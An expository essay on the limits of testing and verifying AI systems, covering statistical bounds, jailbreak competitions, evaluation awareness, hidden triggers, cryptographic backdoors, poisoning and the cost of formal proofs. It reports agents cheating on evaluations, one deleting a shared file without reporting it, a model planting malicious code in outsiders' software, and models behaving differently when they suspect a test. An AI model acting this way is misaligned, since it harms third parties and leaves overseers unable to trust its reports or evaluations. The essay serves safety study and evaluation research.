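Test results apply to real use only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood list what an assessor has to establish, including that future inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs, that the testers catch every failure, and that no unnoticed feature of the environment affects the system. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a product did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

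They insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of inputs, in which it no longer does its normal job. If that combination never occurs in the old records but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software will fail there. But how much this matters depends on the target. If the two distributions differ in one case in 10,000, the failure rate can rise by at most 1 in 10,000. That hardly affects a target of 1 in 1,000, though it makes a target of 1 in a billion meaningless.

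People keep finding new uses for AI models, so last year's tests may not represent this year's conversations. Developers can respond by drawing new tests from recent use. The variety of conversations is less of a problem, because tests can bound a failure rate even if every later input is new, as long as the inputs come from the same source. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that records of an operating system's past runs are useless for bounding its failure rate, because exactly the same long sequences of inputs would have to occur again. But 3,000 random pairs of 32-bit numbers will almost certainly never recur either, and testing an addition program on them still bounds its failure rate.

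Adversaries are a more serious problem, because they search for inputs that cause failures. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in November 2026, and that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The most resistant model broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, a thousand attempts against that model would have a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same formula as before. Real attackers do better, since they learn from their failures and can reuse whatever works.

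The useful measure of a system's security against attackers is how much effort an attack takes. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the institute's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The problem attackers pose therefore does not simply grow as models advance.

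Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Even for Ashmore's small control program, checking the answers took most of the time. The program alone could handle about a million cases a second, compared with 320 when the answers were checked. Checking is harder when the task is open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan test in which an AI agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A tester who checked only whether free space had increased would have recorded a success.

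A checker that misses some failures can still support the bound if it catches a known share c of them. The bound then requires 3/(cp) clean tests instead of 3/p, so a checker that catches half of the failures doubles the number of tests. But c is usually unknown. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its own search for cheating in AI test records may have missed cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also looked for cheating, such as searching the internet for the answers. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that cheating occurred in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The journalist 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告* ("latest safety evaluation report"), gives cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% across five models, each with 475 runs, and reports that neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning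 exposed every case.

Gray Swan's December 2026 figures put the share of runs with cheating at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Failures this frequent are easy to find, since 400 independent tests would almost always reveal even a rate of 0.8%. But Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, and repeating one scenario gives little information about others. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from real work, it might still cheat in up to 11% of such scenarios. The figures compare models on a fixed set of tasks and are not estimates of failure rates in use.

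They also do not support the idea that cheating increases with capability, since one of OpenAI's most capable models had the lowest rate. According to 茄子, UK AISI attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, and not to its capability alone.

The bound also assumes that the system stays the same. Each new version of a model needs new tests, because the bound applies only to the version tested. Retesting is a small burden if 3,000 tests are enough, but a heavy one if the target requires billions. A model can also change without a new version if it keeps notes from one conversation to the next. If every conversation starts afresh, a tester can treat the whole conversation as one input, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for programs that reset themselves after each task.

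### Systems that notice the test

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that rarely arises with ordinary programs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 such tests but suspects that it is being tested in 96% of them. The other 120 tests are the only direct evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion, and they bound its failure rate in that condition at about 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 75,000 tests at the same rate of suspicion. This is the pessimistic reading, because a model can suspect a test without acting any differently.

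Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its investigators examined internal states as well as outputs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Testers would need such an estimate to correct their results for the effect.

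A model's belief that it is in a test may make its behaviour better or worse. In a July 2026 security test at UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. This belief went along with worse behaviour, and the researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence of a fault in the model. Newer models behaved better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to greater awareness of the test.

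A model can detect a test only through its inputs. If testers replay a real conversation exactly, a model with fixed weights and no other information cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Test awareness therefore depends on test inputs having a different distribution from inputs in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) accordingly advises developers to give their test environments realistic data and tool responses. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that take actions. Once an agent takes an action that isn't in the original record, testers have to invent what happens next, and they can't let the agent carry out a real attack to find out.

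The better a model is at spotting small inconsistencies, the more realistic those inventions need to be, so this difficulty tends to grow with capability. It is less closely tied to size, because although larger models have generally been more capable, adding neurons connected through weights of zero makes a model larger without making it more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

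## Hidden triggers and internal memory

A trigger is a rare input, or history of inputs, that switches a system to different behaviour. Bounding the system's failure rate gives little protection against triggers. Three thousand clean tests can show that triggers are rare in ordinary use, but not that there are none. A single trigger is enough to do harm if somebody knows it, or if it is a date that will eventually arrive. To rule out every trigger by black-box testing, testers need to know something about the system's internals, in particular how much memory it has.

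### Testing a machine that has memory

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore described thought experiments on a sealed machine with a fixed number of states. The machine's output and next state depend only on its current state and the latest input. Engineers call this a finite-state machine. A simple example is a turnstile, which is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, or has no effect if it is already unlocked. A push does nothing if the turnstile is locked; otherwise it lets one person through and locks the turnstile again.

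Moore asked how a tester could establish that a black box behaves exactly as such a specification requires, a task now called conformance testing. The question became practical in the late 1980s, when engineers needed to test communication protocols. Lee and Yannakakis (1996) surveyed the methods in *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines*. In another article, *Conformance Testing*, they explain that the task is impossible without further assumptions. If the longest test has N inputs, the machine may behave correctly for all N and fail on the next one. The computer scientist Jan Peleska calls this the time-bomb problem.

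Testers can solve the problem if they know an upper limit on the number of states. For example, if a turnstile has at most two states and the tester can reset it to its starting state before each test, three tests are enough.

| Inputs | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| push, push | stays shut, stays shut |
| coin, coin, push | nothing, nothing, opens |
| coin, push, push | nothing, opens, stays shut |

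A push has a different result in each state, so pushing the turnstile shows which state it was in. The turnstile stays shut if the first input is a push but opens if a coin comes first, so the coin must have moved it to a different state. Since we assume a cap of two states, there can be no others. Together, the three tests try both inputs in both states, and a final push confirms that the turnstile ended up in the right state. Any turnstile within the cap that passes all three tests is correct for every sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

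Suppose a faulty turnstile also opens on the third unpaid push in a row. It passes all three tests, because none of them contains three unpaid pushes. It needs two extra locked states to count the pushes.

M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978) independently showed how to allow for extra states. To detect any fault that adds at most k states, the tester takes the machine to each state in the specification, enters every possible sequence of k + 1 inputs, and checks which state it ends in. For the turnstile, this takes 3 × 2<sup>k</sup> tests. Two extra states need 12 tests, ten need 3,072, and forty need about 3.3 trillion.

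For a specification with n states and p possible inputs, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, give the total length of the tests, up to a constant factor, as

n<sup>2</sup>(n + k)p<sup>k+1</sup>.

The number of inputs needed for testing grows exponentially with the number of extra states the machine may have, but not with the number of states in the specification. With ten possible inputs, testing against a 1,000-state specification takes roughly 10<sup>10</sup> inputs if the machine has no extra states. Testing against a two-state specification takes more than 10<sup>14</sup>, over ten thousand times as many, if the machine may have twelve extra states.

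Testers seldom have grounds for assuming a small cap on the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that one additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, for example from one thousand to two thousand. They propose limiting how many inputs it takes to reach the extra states instead of how many extra states there are. They assume that a tester can reach every state by following one of a list of planned scenarios and then entering at most k more inputs. They prove that several existing methods, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, already detect every fault in such machines. The 3,072 tests that allow for ten extra states in the turnstile therefore also cover some turnstiles with about 3,000 states. Their proof answered the engineer Frederick Hennie, who in 1964 asked for practical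 tests that would still work if a fault greatly increased the number of states.

### The combination lock

A hidden state is hardest to find when only one long sequence of inputs leads to it, as in a combination lock, another of Moore's examples. Suppose a lock has ten keys and a twelve-digit code. Each correct digit moves it to the next state, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start, so the lock has 13 states, one for each number of correct digits from 0 to 12. It gives no sign of progress until it opens.

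There are 10<sup>12</sup> possible codes, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32 years. Peled and colleagues prove that no cleverer strategy avoids this. If a tester presses fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> keys, at least one twelve-digit sequence never occurs. A lock with that code would have responded exactly like a machine that never opens, so the tester can't know which of the two they are testing.

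Anyone with the lock's transition table, which lists where each key leads from each state, can find the code almost at once. With 13 states and 10 keys, the table has 130 entries. In each state before the last, exactly one key leads onwards, and these keys in order are the code. A thirteenth digit would multiply the black-box tester's work by ten but add only ten entries to the table. The system is tiny, and the tester's difficulty comes from not being able to see inside it.

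Even partial access can be enough. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, a tester can find the first digit in at most ten presses, then enter it and try each possible second digit, and so on, finding the whole code in at most 780 presses. Lee and Yannakakis use the term "status message" for a signal that reveals the current state, and note that engineers can sometimes get one from a communication protocol by reading its variables. *Grey-Box Checking* (2006) deals with systems in which testers know the structure of only some components. If they can analyse each component separately, the work required does not depend on the size of the known components.

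Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological". They also studied machines whose transitions were chosen at random. In almost all of these, the number of inputs needed to reach a state grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas in a lock it grows in proportion to the number of states. Going from a thousand states to a million therefore doubles the number of inputs needed in a typical random machine. Testers can find a fault in such a machine fairly quickly, but they still need the exponentially long tests to be certain that there is none. Also, somebody who plants a trigger will not choose its position at random.

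### Two rules that fit the same evidence

Arvan uses a version of the time-bomb problem to argue that nobody can reliably align AI, or make it act according to human values. Even a chessboard, with only 64 squares, allows more sequences of play than there are atoms in the universe. Arvan puts ChatGPT at around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters, and users can give it any prompt they can think of. Arvan concludes that the number of functions (rules for turning inputs into outputs) that such a model might have learned is effectively infinite. Researchers can observe the model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it may encounter. For example, no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity.

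Arvan then compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence gathered before that moment fits both rules, as well as infinitely many others with different dates. Arvan infers that no research can establish which rule a model follows until it is too late to prevent the harm. That date has now passed without any model taking power, which rules out the rule in the example but not those with later dates.

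The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but it also fits the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The puzzle does not depend on how complex emeralds are.

A ten-line program can also contain a hidden trigger. Suppose a program adds two numbers correctly except at one particular second, which its author has stored as a 64-bit number. At that second, it adds 1 to the answer. Testers can set the clock forward, but there are more than 10<sup>19</sup> seconds to try. Black-box tests can't rule out such a trigger in a program that behaves like an ordinary adder, but anyone who reads the code will see the stored number immediately.

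The numbers of neurons, parameters and situations therefore add nothing to the comparison of the two rules. Size matters to a different premise, that researchers can study a large model's internals only by observing them in particular situations, as they do its outputs. If so, looking inside only provides more evidence of the same limited kind. The reader of the ten-line program isn't limited in this way, because the text determines what the program will do in the future. Arvan's conclusion depends on whether anyone can read a neural network like a program, and the number of parameters alone does not settle that.

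The number of possible bad rules doesn't make it likely that a model has learned one, because infinitely many possibilities can share a small total probability. For example, the sum 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/400 and so on never exceeds 1/50. A model would follow a rule with a date in it only if something in its training had favoured that rule over a simpler one without a date. The model would also need to know the date, and testers can give it a false one. Testers would find it much harder to simulate convincingly a situation in which the model has power over humanity, and the model may notice the pretence.

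Arvan proposes controlling AI the way society controls people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. People's past conduct also fits many rules about what they will do next, so the argument about the two rules applies to them too.

### Different internals, same behaviour

White-box analysis faces a separate difficulty because networks with different internals can behave identically. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with the weights attached to them, changes the order of the network's internal values but doesn't change its output for any input. Wide layers allow vast numbers of such swaps, but the difficulty arises with only two neurons, so it doesn't come from size.

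Agarwal uses such swaps in a proof that no verification procedure can always be right while also covering every possible input and finishing in a reasonable time. According to Agarwal, a sound procedure must give both versions of a network the same verdict, yet one version may be aligned and the other not. However, the two versions give the same outputs even for inputs that nobody has tried, so if one never lies to its users, the other never does either.

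The evidence Agarwal cites concerns systems that behave the same way on the inputs seen so far but differently on others. In one experiment, researchers trained AI agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. The agents learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin. During training, they behaved just like agents that pursued the coin, but a tester could tell the two kinds apart by moving the coin.

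Another part of the proof repeats the time-bomb problem. A procedure with limited time can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may behave identically on all of them but differently on others. This is true of black-box testing, but a procedure that reads the weights has other evidence, just as someone with the lock's table can rule out a trillion codes by reading 130 entries. Agarwal accepts that researchers can obtain guarantees that are statistical, cover a limited range of inputs, or take a very long time to compute. Agarwal also says that a successful method of reading a network's internals should describe two networks the same way if they differ only by swaps, and differently if one is aligned and the other isn't.

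### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Reading the lock's table or the adder's text reveals the trigger, but cryptographers have proved that inspection can also fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The company secretly gives the model a backdoor, a set of triggers that only someone with a secret key can produce. It can then sell applicants small changes that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested. The bank's accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain a trigger.

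Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that the company can hide a backdoor in any model if the bank can only query it. No feasible amount of computing would let the bank find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some working triggers wouldn't help the bank produce new ones, and training the model further might not remove the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), black-box undetectability needs only a minimal assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

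The results are narrower if the bank has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that backdoors can still be undetectable in two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features and a neural network with a single layer of randomly weighted neurons between input and output. No efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For the first kind of model, these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the second, the problem is to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, later researchers extended this result to a wider class of neural networks and to language models. But they relied on indistinguishability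 obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that remains far from practical.

None of these proofs relies on the model being too large to inspect. A network with a single hidden layer is very simple by today's standards. Inspection fails because an adversary has tied the trigger to a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so the bank is in the same position as someone looking for the secret key of a good cipher. The theorems establish that such sabotage is possible, but they are not evidence that honest training produces it by accident.

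Whether a defender can find a hidden trigger also depends on how the attacker installed it. Many attacks on language models use poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples with chosen responses to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on such examples. The training procedure must learn the rule from these examples to install the backdoor, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either.

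Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the rule came from a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which someone testing a combination lock lacks. It doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 white-box results.

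### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see. Its methods build on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s.

Suppose a program should multiply a 32-bit integer by 7, wrapping round when the answer is too large, but gives wrong answers for a few secret numbers. A user can still compute 7x reliably without reading the program or knowing its triggers. The user picks a random 32-bit number r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs is equally likely to be any 32-bit number, so the program almost certainly won't receive a trigger, even if x is one. If the program is wrong for one number in a thousand, the result has at most a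 1 in 500 chance of being wrong, whichever x an attacker chooses. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the risk further.

The method works because the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of the method work for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules. They assume nothing about the suspect model's structure or size. Nobody has found a similar pattern for open-ended conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day protect real models.

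Adding random noise to the input can also disrupt some triggers. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that an attacker can defeat this by corrupting the model's answers for all the inputs close to a chosen one, so that the noisy versions get the wrong answer too. Their own method avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs from across the whole range.

Customers can also guard against backdoors by controlling how a model is trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a training company could prove to its customer that it had correctly run an agreed procedure, using random numbers it could not choose. Producing the proof would take the company considerably more computing than the training alone. The proof would also be of limited use to a customer who depends on the company's expertise to design the procedure.

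## How the effort of proving software correct grows with size

A proof that a program meets its specification rules out every trigger that would make it violate that specification, including triggers nobody has thought to look for. The usual objection is that such proofs take too much work, and for real software they often run to many times the length of the code. In practice, though, the work grows much more slowly than the number of paths through the program, which can double with every few extra lines and makes testing every path hopeless. How fast the work grows depends on how tightly the program's parts are connected and how much the specification requires.

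### Proving one component

A weather station might use a procedure called "largest" to find the day's highest temperature. Its specification has two parts. The precondition, which the rest of the program must guarantee, is that the list of temperatures contains at least one number. The postcondition, which the procedure must then guarantee, is that the result is a number from the list that no other entry exceeds.

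The procedure stores the first number in the list as "best". It then reads the remaining numbers in order, replacing best whenever it finds a higher one, and returns best at the end. Each comparison can go either way, so a list of 1,000 numbers allows 2<sup>999</sup> paths.

The proof avoids following these paths by using an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round its loop. Here the invariant is that best is the highest number read so far. An induction like the one for the adder shows that this always holds. It is true when the procedure has read only one number, and it stays true after each new number because the procedure replaces best exactly when the new number is higher. When the list runs out, the numbers read so far are the whole list, so the invariant gives the postcondition. The proof must also show that the loop ends, which follows because the count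 of unread numbers falls by one each time. The proof is the same length for ten numbers as for ten million.

Finding the invariant usually takes the most thought. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes most of the routine reasoning to an automatic solver. But Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that programmers often still have to supply invariants and other hints when the solver gets stuck, and that most developers have never learned the logic this requires.

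### Joining the components

Suppose the weather station also has a procedure "smallest", and a third, "spread", which calls the other two and subtracts the smallest temperature from the largest. To prove that spread returns the gap between the highest and lowest temperatures, an engineer needs only the specifications of largest and smallest, not the loops inside them. The engineer checks that spread never passes them an empty list, assumes their postconditions, and does one line of arithmetic. If a programmer later replaces largest with a faster version, the new version needs its own proof, but the proof of spread still holds.

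This method is called compositional proof. Suppose a program has n components of similar size, and verifying each one takes an amount of work c once the specifications of the others are available. Verifying the whole program then takes about nc, so doubling its length doubles the work. The number of paths through a program can grow exponentially with its length. A hundred components in a row, each with ten two-way branches, allow up to 2<sup>1,000</sup> paths. Even examining every path within each component separately would involve only 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 cases.

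Proving components separately saves effort only if their interfaces are narrow. A component's interface is everything about it that the proofs of other components rely on. The interface of `largest` is two short conditions. If `spread` also relied on the order in which `largest` read the list, or on some value that `largest` left in memory, the specification of `largest` would have to include those details. In the worst case, the specification would be as long as the code, and separating the components would save no effort.

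### When components share state

Interfaces tend to widen when components share state. In a bank's software, the procedures for making a transfer, charging a fee and closing an account may all change the same table of balances. The proof relies on invariants about that table, such as "no closed account holds money". Any procedure that can write to the table could break any of them, so someone has to check every combination of procedure and invariant.

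Suppose each new feature adds one procedure and two invariants. Each procedure has to preserve only its own two invariants if the features keep their data private, but it has to preserve the invariants of every feature if they all share the same data.

| Features | Invariants | Checks with private data | Checks with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 20,000 |

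With shared data, doubling the number of features quadruples the number of checks, even if no individual procedure becomes longer or more complicated. Many of these checks will be trivial, because a procedure that never touches closed accounts can't break a rule about them, and tools can often handle such cases automatically.

Programs whose parts run at the same time are even harder to verify, because one part can change data while another is using it. In 1976, Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for such programs. An engineer first verifies each part as if it ran alone, then checks that no step of one part can falsify a statement that another part's proof relies on. Two parts with 1,000 steps each give about two million combinations to check.

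Programmers can avoid most of this work by changing the design to use a lock, which lets only one part of the program use some data at a time. The invariant then has to hold only when the lock is free, and a part that holds the lock can treat the data as private. The program may be just as long, but the work of proving it correct is again mostly the sum of the work for each component.

### What large proofs have cost

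The best-known record of this effort comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central program that controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

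Klein and colleagues attributed about nine of the 20 person-years to tools, libraries and other general groundwork that they would not have to repeat, and expected to need about six to verify a similar kernel. They had also designed seL4 to make the proof easier. The verified version ran on a single processor and mostly ignored interruptions while working, which avoided the Owicki and Gries problem.

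The seL4 team could not avoid shared data, and this made one late change hard to verify. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are records of what each program may do. After finishing the first stage of the proof, the team added a new kind of capability that lets a program reply once to a message and then disappears. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants about how capabilities are created and removed, and the team had to repair these and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took about a person-year, or 17% of the effort spent on the proof until then. An estimate based on the number of changed lines would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

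CompCert, which the computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, is easier to divide. It is a compiler that translates C source code into machine instructions, and its proof establishes that the translation preserves the program's meaning. CompCert works in more than a dozen stages, each with its own proof. Each stage passes its result to the next in a defined language, and that definition is the interface between them. If every stage preserves meaning, so does the whole chain, and a new stage needs only one more proof. According to Dafny, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. That ratio is about a third of seL4's, partly because Leroy wrote most of the compiler in the proof tool's own language, which is easier to reason about than C, and perhaps also because CompCert's stages are separate.

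Astrée, a static analysis tool built in Paris by Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues, was used on a much longer program than seL4 but proved much less about it. In 2003 it verified that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, could not produce errors such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. It did not prove that the software would fly the aircraft correctly. The program was 15 times as long as seL4, but the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer, and nobody had to write a proof by hand.

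Astrée works out a range of possible values for each variable at each point in the program. If a speed lies between 0 and 500 and the program divides by the speed plus 1, the divisor lies between 1 and 501, so it can't be zero. Where two branches meet, Astrée can merge their ranges instead of following each branch separately, which stops the number of paths from multiplying. Merging can cause false alarms. If one branch sets a divisor to −1 and the other to 1, the merged range includes 0, and Astrée warns of a division by zero that can't happen. Its designers removed most such alarms by adding more precise reasoning about patterns that flight software often uses. The software also followed strict rules, and it didn't request extra memory while running or use procedures that call themselves. Astrée could handle so many lines because the code was regular and the property being checked was narrow.

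### Proof length and the size of the specification

Three projects are too few, and too different, to show a rate of growth. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for one inside large proofs, which consist of many lemmas, smaller statements that each have a proof of their own. The study covered 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and from the two largest software proofs in a public archive.

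The study measured the size of a statement by counting the definitions it relies on, directly or through other definitions. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that number, so a statement that relies on twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long. Earlier work on the same kind of proof had found that effort is roughly proportional to proof length. Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the statement's size.

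Quadratic growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of paths. It would be expected if definitions interact in pairs, as the bank's procedures and invariants do, but the measurements don't establish that this is the cause. Much of the evidence comes from a single kernel, and all of it comes from a single proof tool, Isabelle. It also compares lemmas, not whole programs, so it doesn't show that a program twice as long takes four times the work.

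Suppose, though, that the square held exactly. A statement that relies on 1,000 definitions would need a million units of proof. If engineers could divide it into 20 parts with 50 definitions each, every part would need 2,500 units, for a total of 50,000. More generally, dividing a specification of size n into parts of a fixed size s gives

(n/s) × s<sup>2</sup> = ns,

which is proportional to n. The engineers must also prove that the parts fit together, and that proof is short only if the interfaces are narrow. A quadratic law for undivided statements is therefore compatible with near-proportional growth for a well-divided program.

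### The missile-defence dispute

The 1985 argument over the American missile shield centred on whether a very large system can be divided in this way. A government study had estimated in 1983 that the shield's software would need 10 million lines of code, and Adams reports in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* that some analysts later put the figure above 40 million. Judging by seL4, verifying 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years if effort is proportional to length, or about 26 million if it grows with the square of the length.

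Parnas listed six features of the system that made it impossible to trust, and only one was about size. The system would have to track targets and tell them from decoys without knowing the characteristics of either in advance. It would run on a network under enemy attack, so nobody could predict which parts would be working. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions. A war would be too short for repairs, and the software would have to meet strict deadlines under an unknown load. The feature about size was that it would combine many sensors and weapons, each with its own large programs, into a system bigger than any before it.

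Parnas wrote that these technical features made the task harder "independent of size". A hundred-line program for recognising decoys would have the same problem if its author didn't know what the decoys looked like. A proof would not help, because the specification would rest on guesses about the enemy. The lack of realistic tests also mattered, since in Parnas's experience military software became reliable only through use and repair. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix faults, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

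Even Parnas's point about size was partly about structure. Parnas wrote that difficulty increases with the size of the system, the number of parts that people can modify independently, and the number of interfaces between them. Adams gives the example of an American military communications network that carried messages well enough in routine use, but whose performance fell sharply in an exercise that connected more regional centres.

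The Eastport group, the panel from which Parnas had resigned, replied that the architecture could change the problem. The group, chaired by the computer scientist Danny Cohen, agreed that software for a tightly coordinated defence, in which every weapon's actions depend on all the others, might be unmanageable. It recommended a loosely coupled design, in which battle stations make most decisions alone and exchange little information. Engineers could then test a few stations and infer how a large number would behave. Two stations would sometimes waste a shot by firing at the same missile, but the software would be simpler.

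This is a sound answer to the argument from size. If all the stations run the same program and interact through a narrow interface, engineers need to verify the program and the interface only once, however many stations there are. It answers the rest of Parnas's list less well. Even with loose coupling, engineers wouldn't know what enemy decoys will look like, and stations with identical software could all make the same mistake. If the stations need each other's observations to pick out the real warheads, the interface may not stay narrow.

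The two sides also had different specifications in mind. According to Adams, Parnas took President Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" literally, while Cohen would have counted any progress towards that goal as a major accomplishment. Cohen and Seitz (1986) added in *Star Wars Software* that the Eastport report dealt only with technical and management questions and had no mandate to propose national policy. Verifying that a shield stops every missile is a different problem from verifying that it stops many, even if the two programs are equally long.

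### Proofs written by AI

For decades, the effort of proving software correct was measured in experts' time. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. How far to trust a proof that passes is a separate question. Ten months later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest demonstration so far, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026).

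Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a software library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Anthropic's model Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the finished proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test's input goes in, across 123 libraries. They establish that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A fuzz test can try only a vanishingly small share of these inputs, which number more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup>.

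The work also turned up faults that years of random testing had missed. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of them. Because of one fault, in the libexpat library, certain inputs could cause a write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

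The proofs concern the compiled machine instructions, not the source code, and are written in Rocq (formerly Coq), which Leroy also used for CompCert. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

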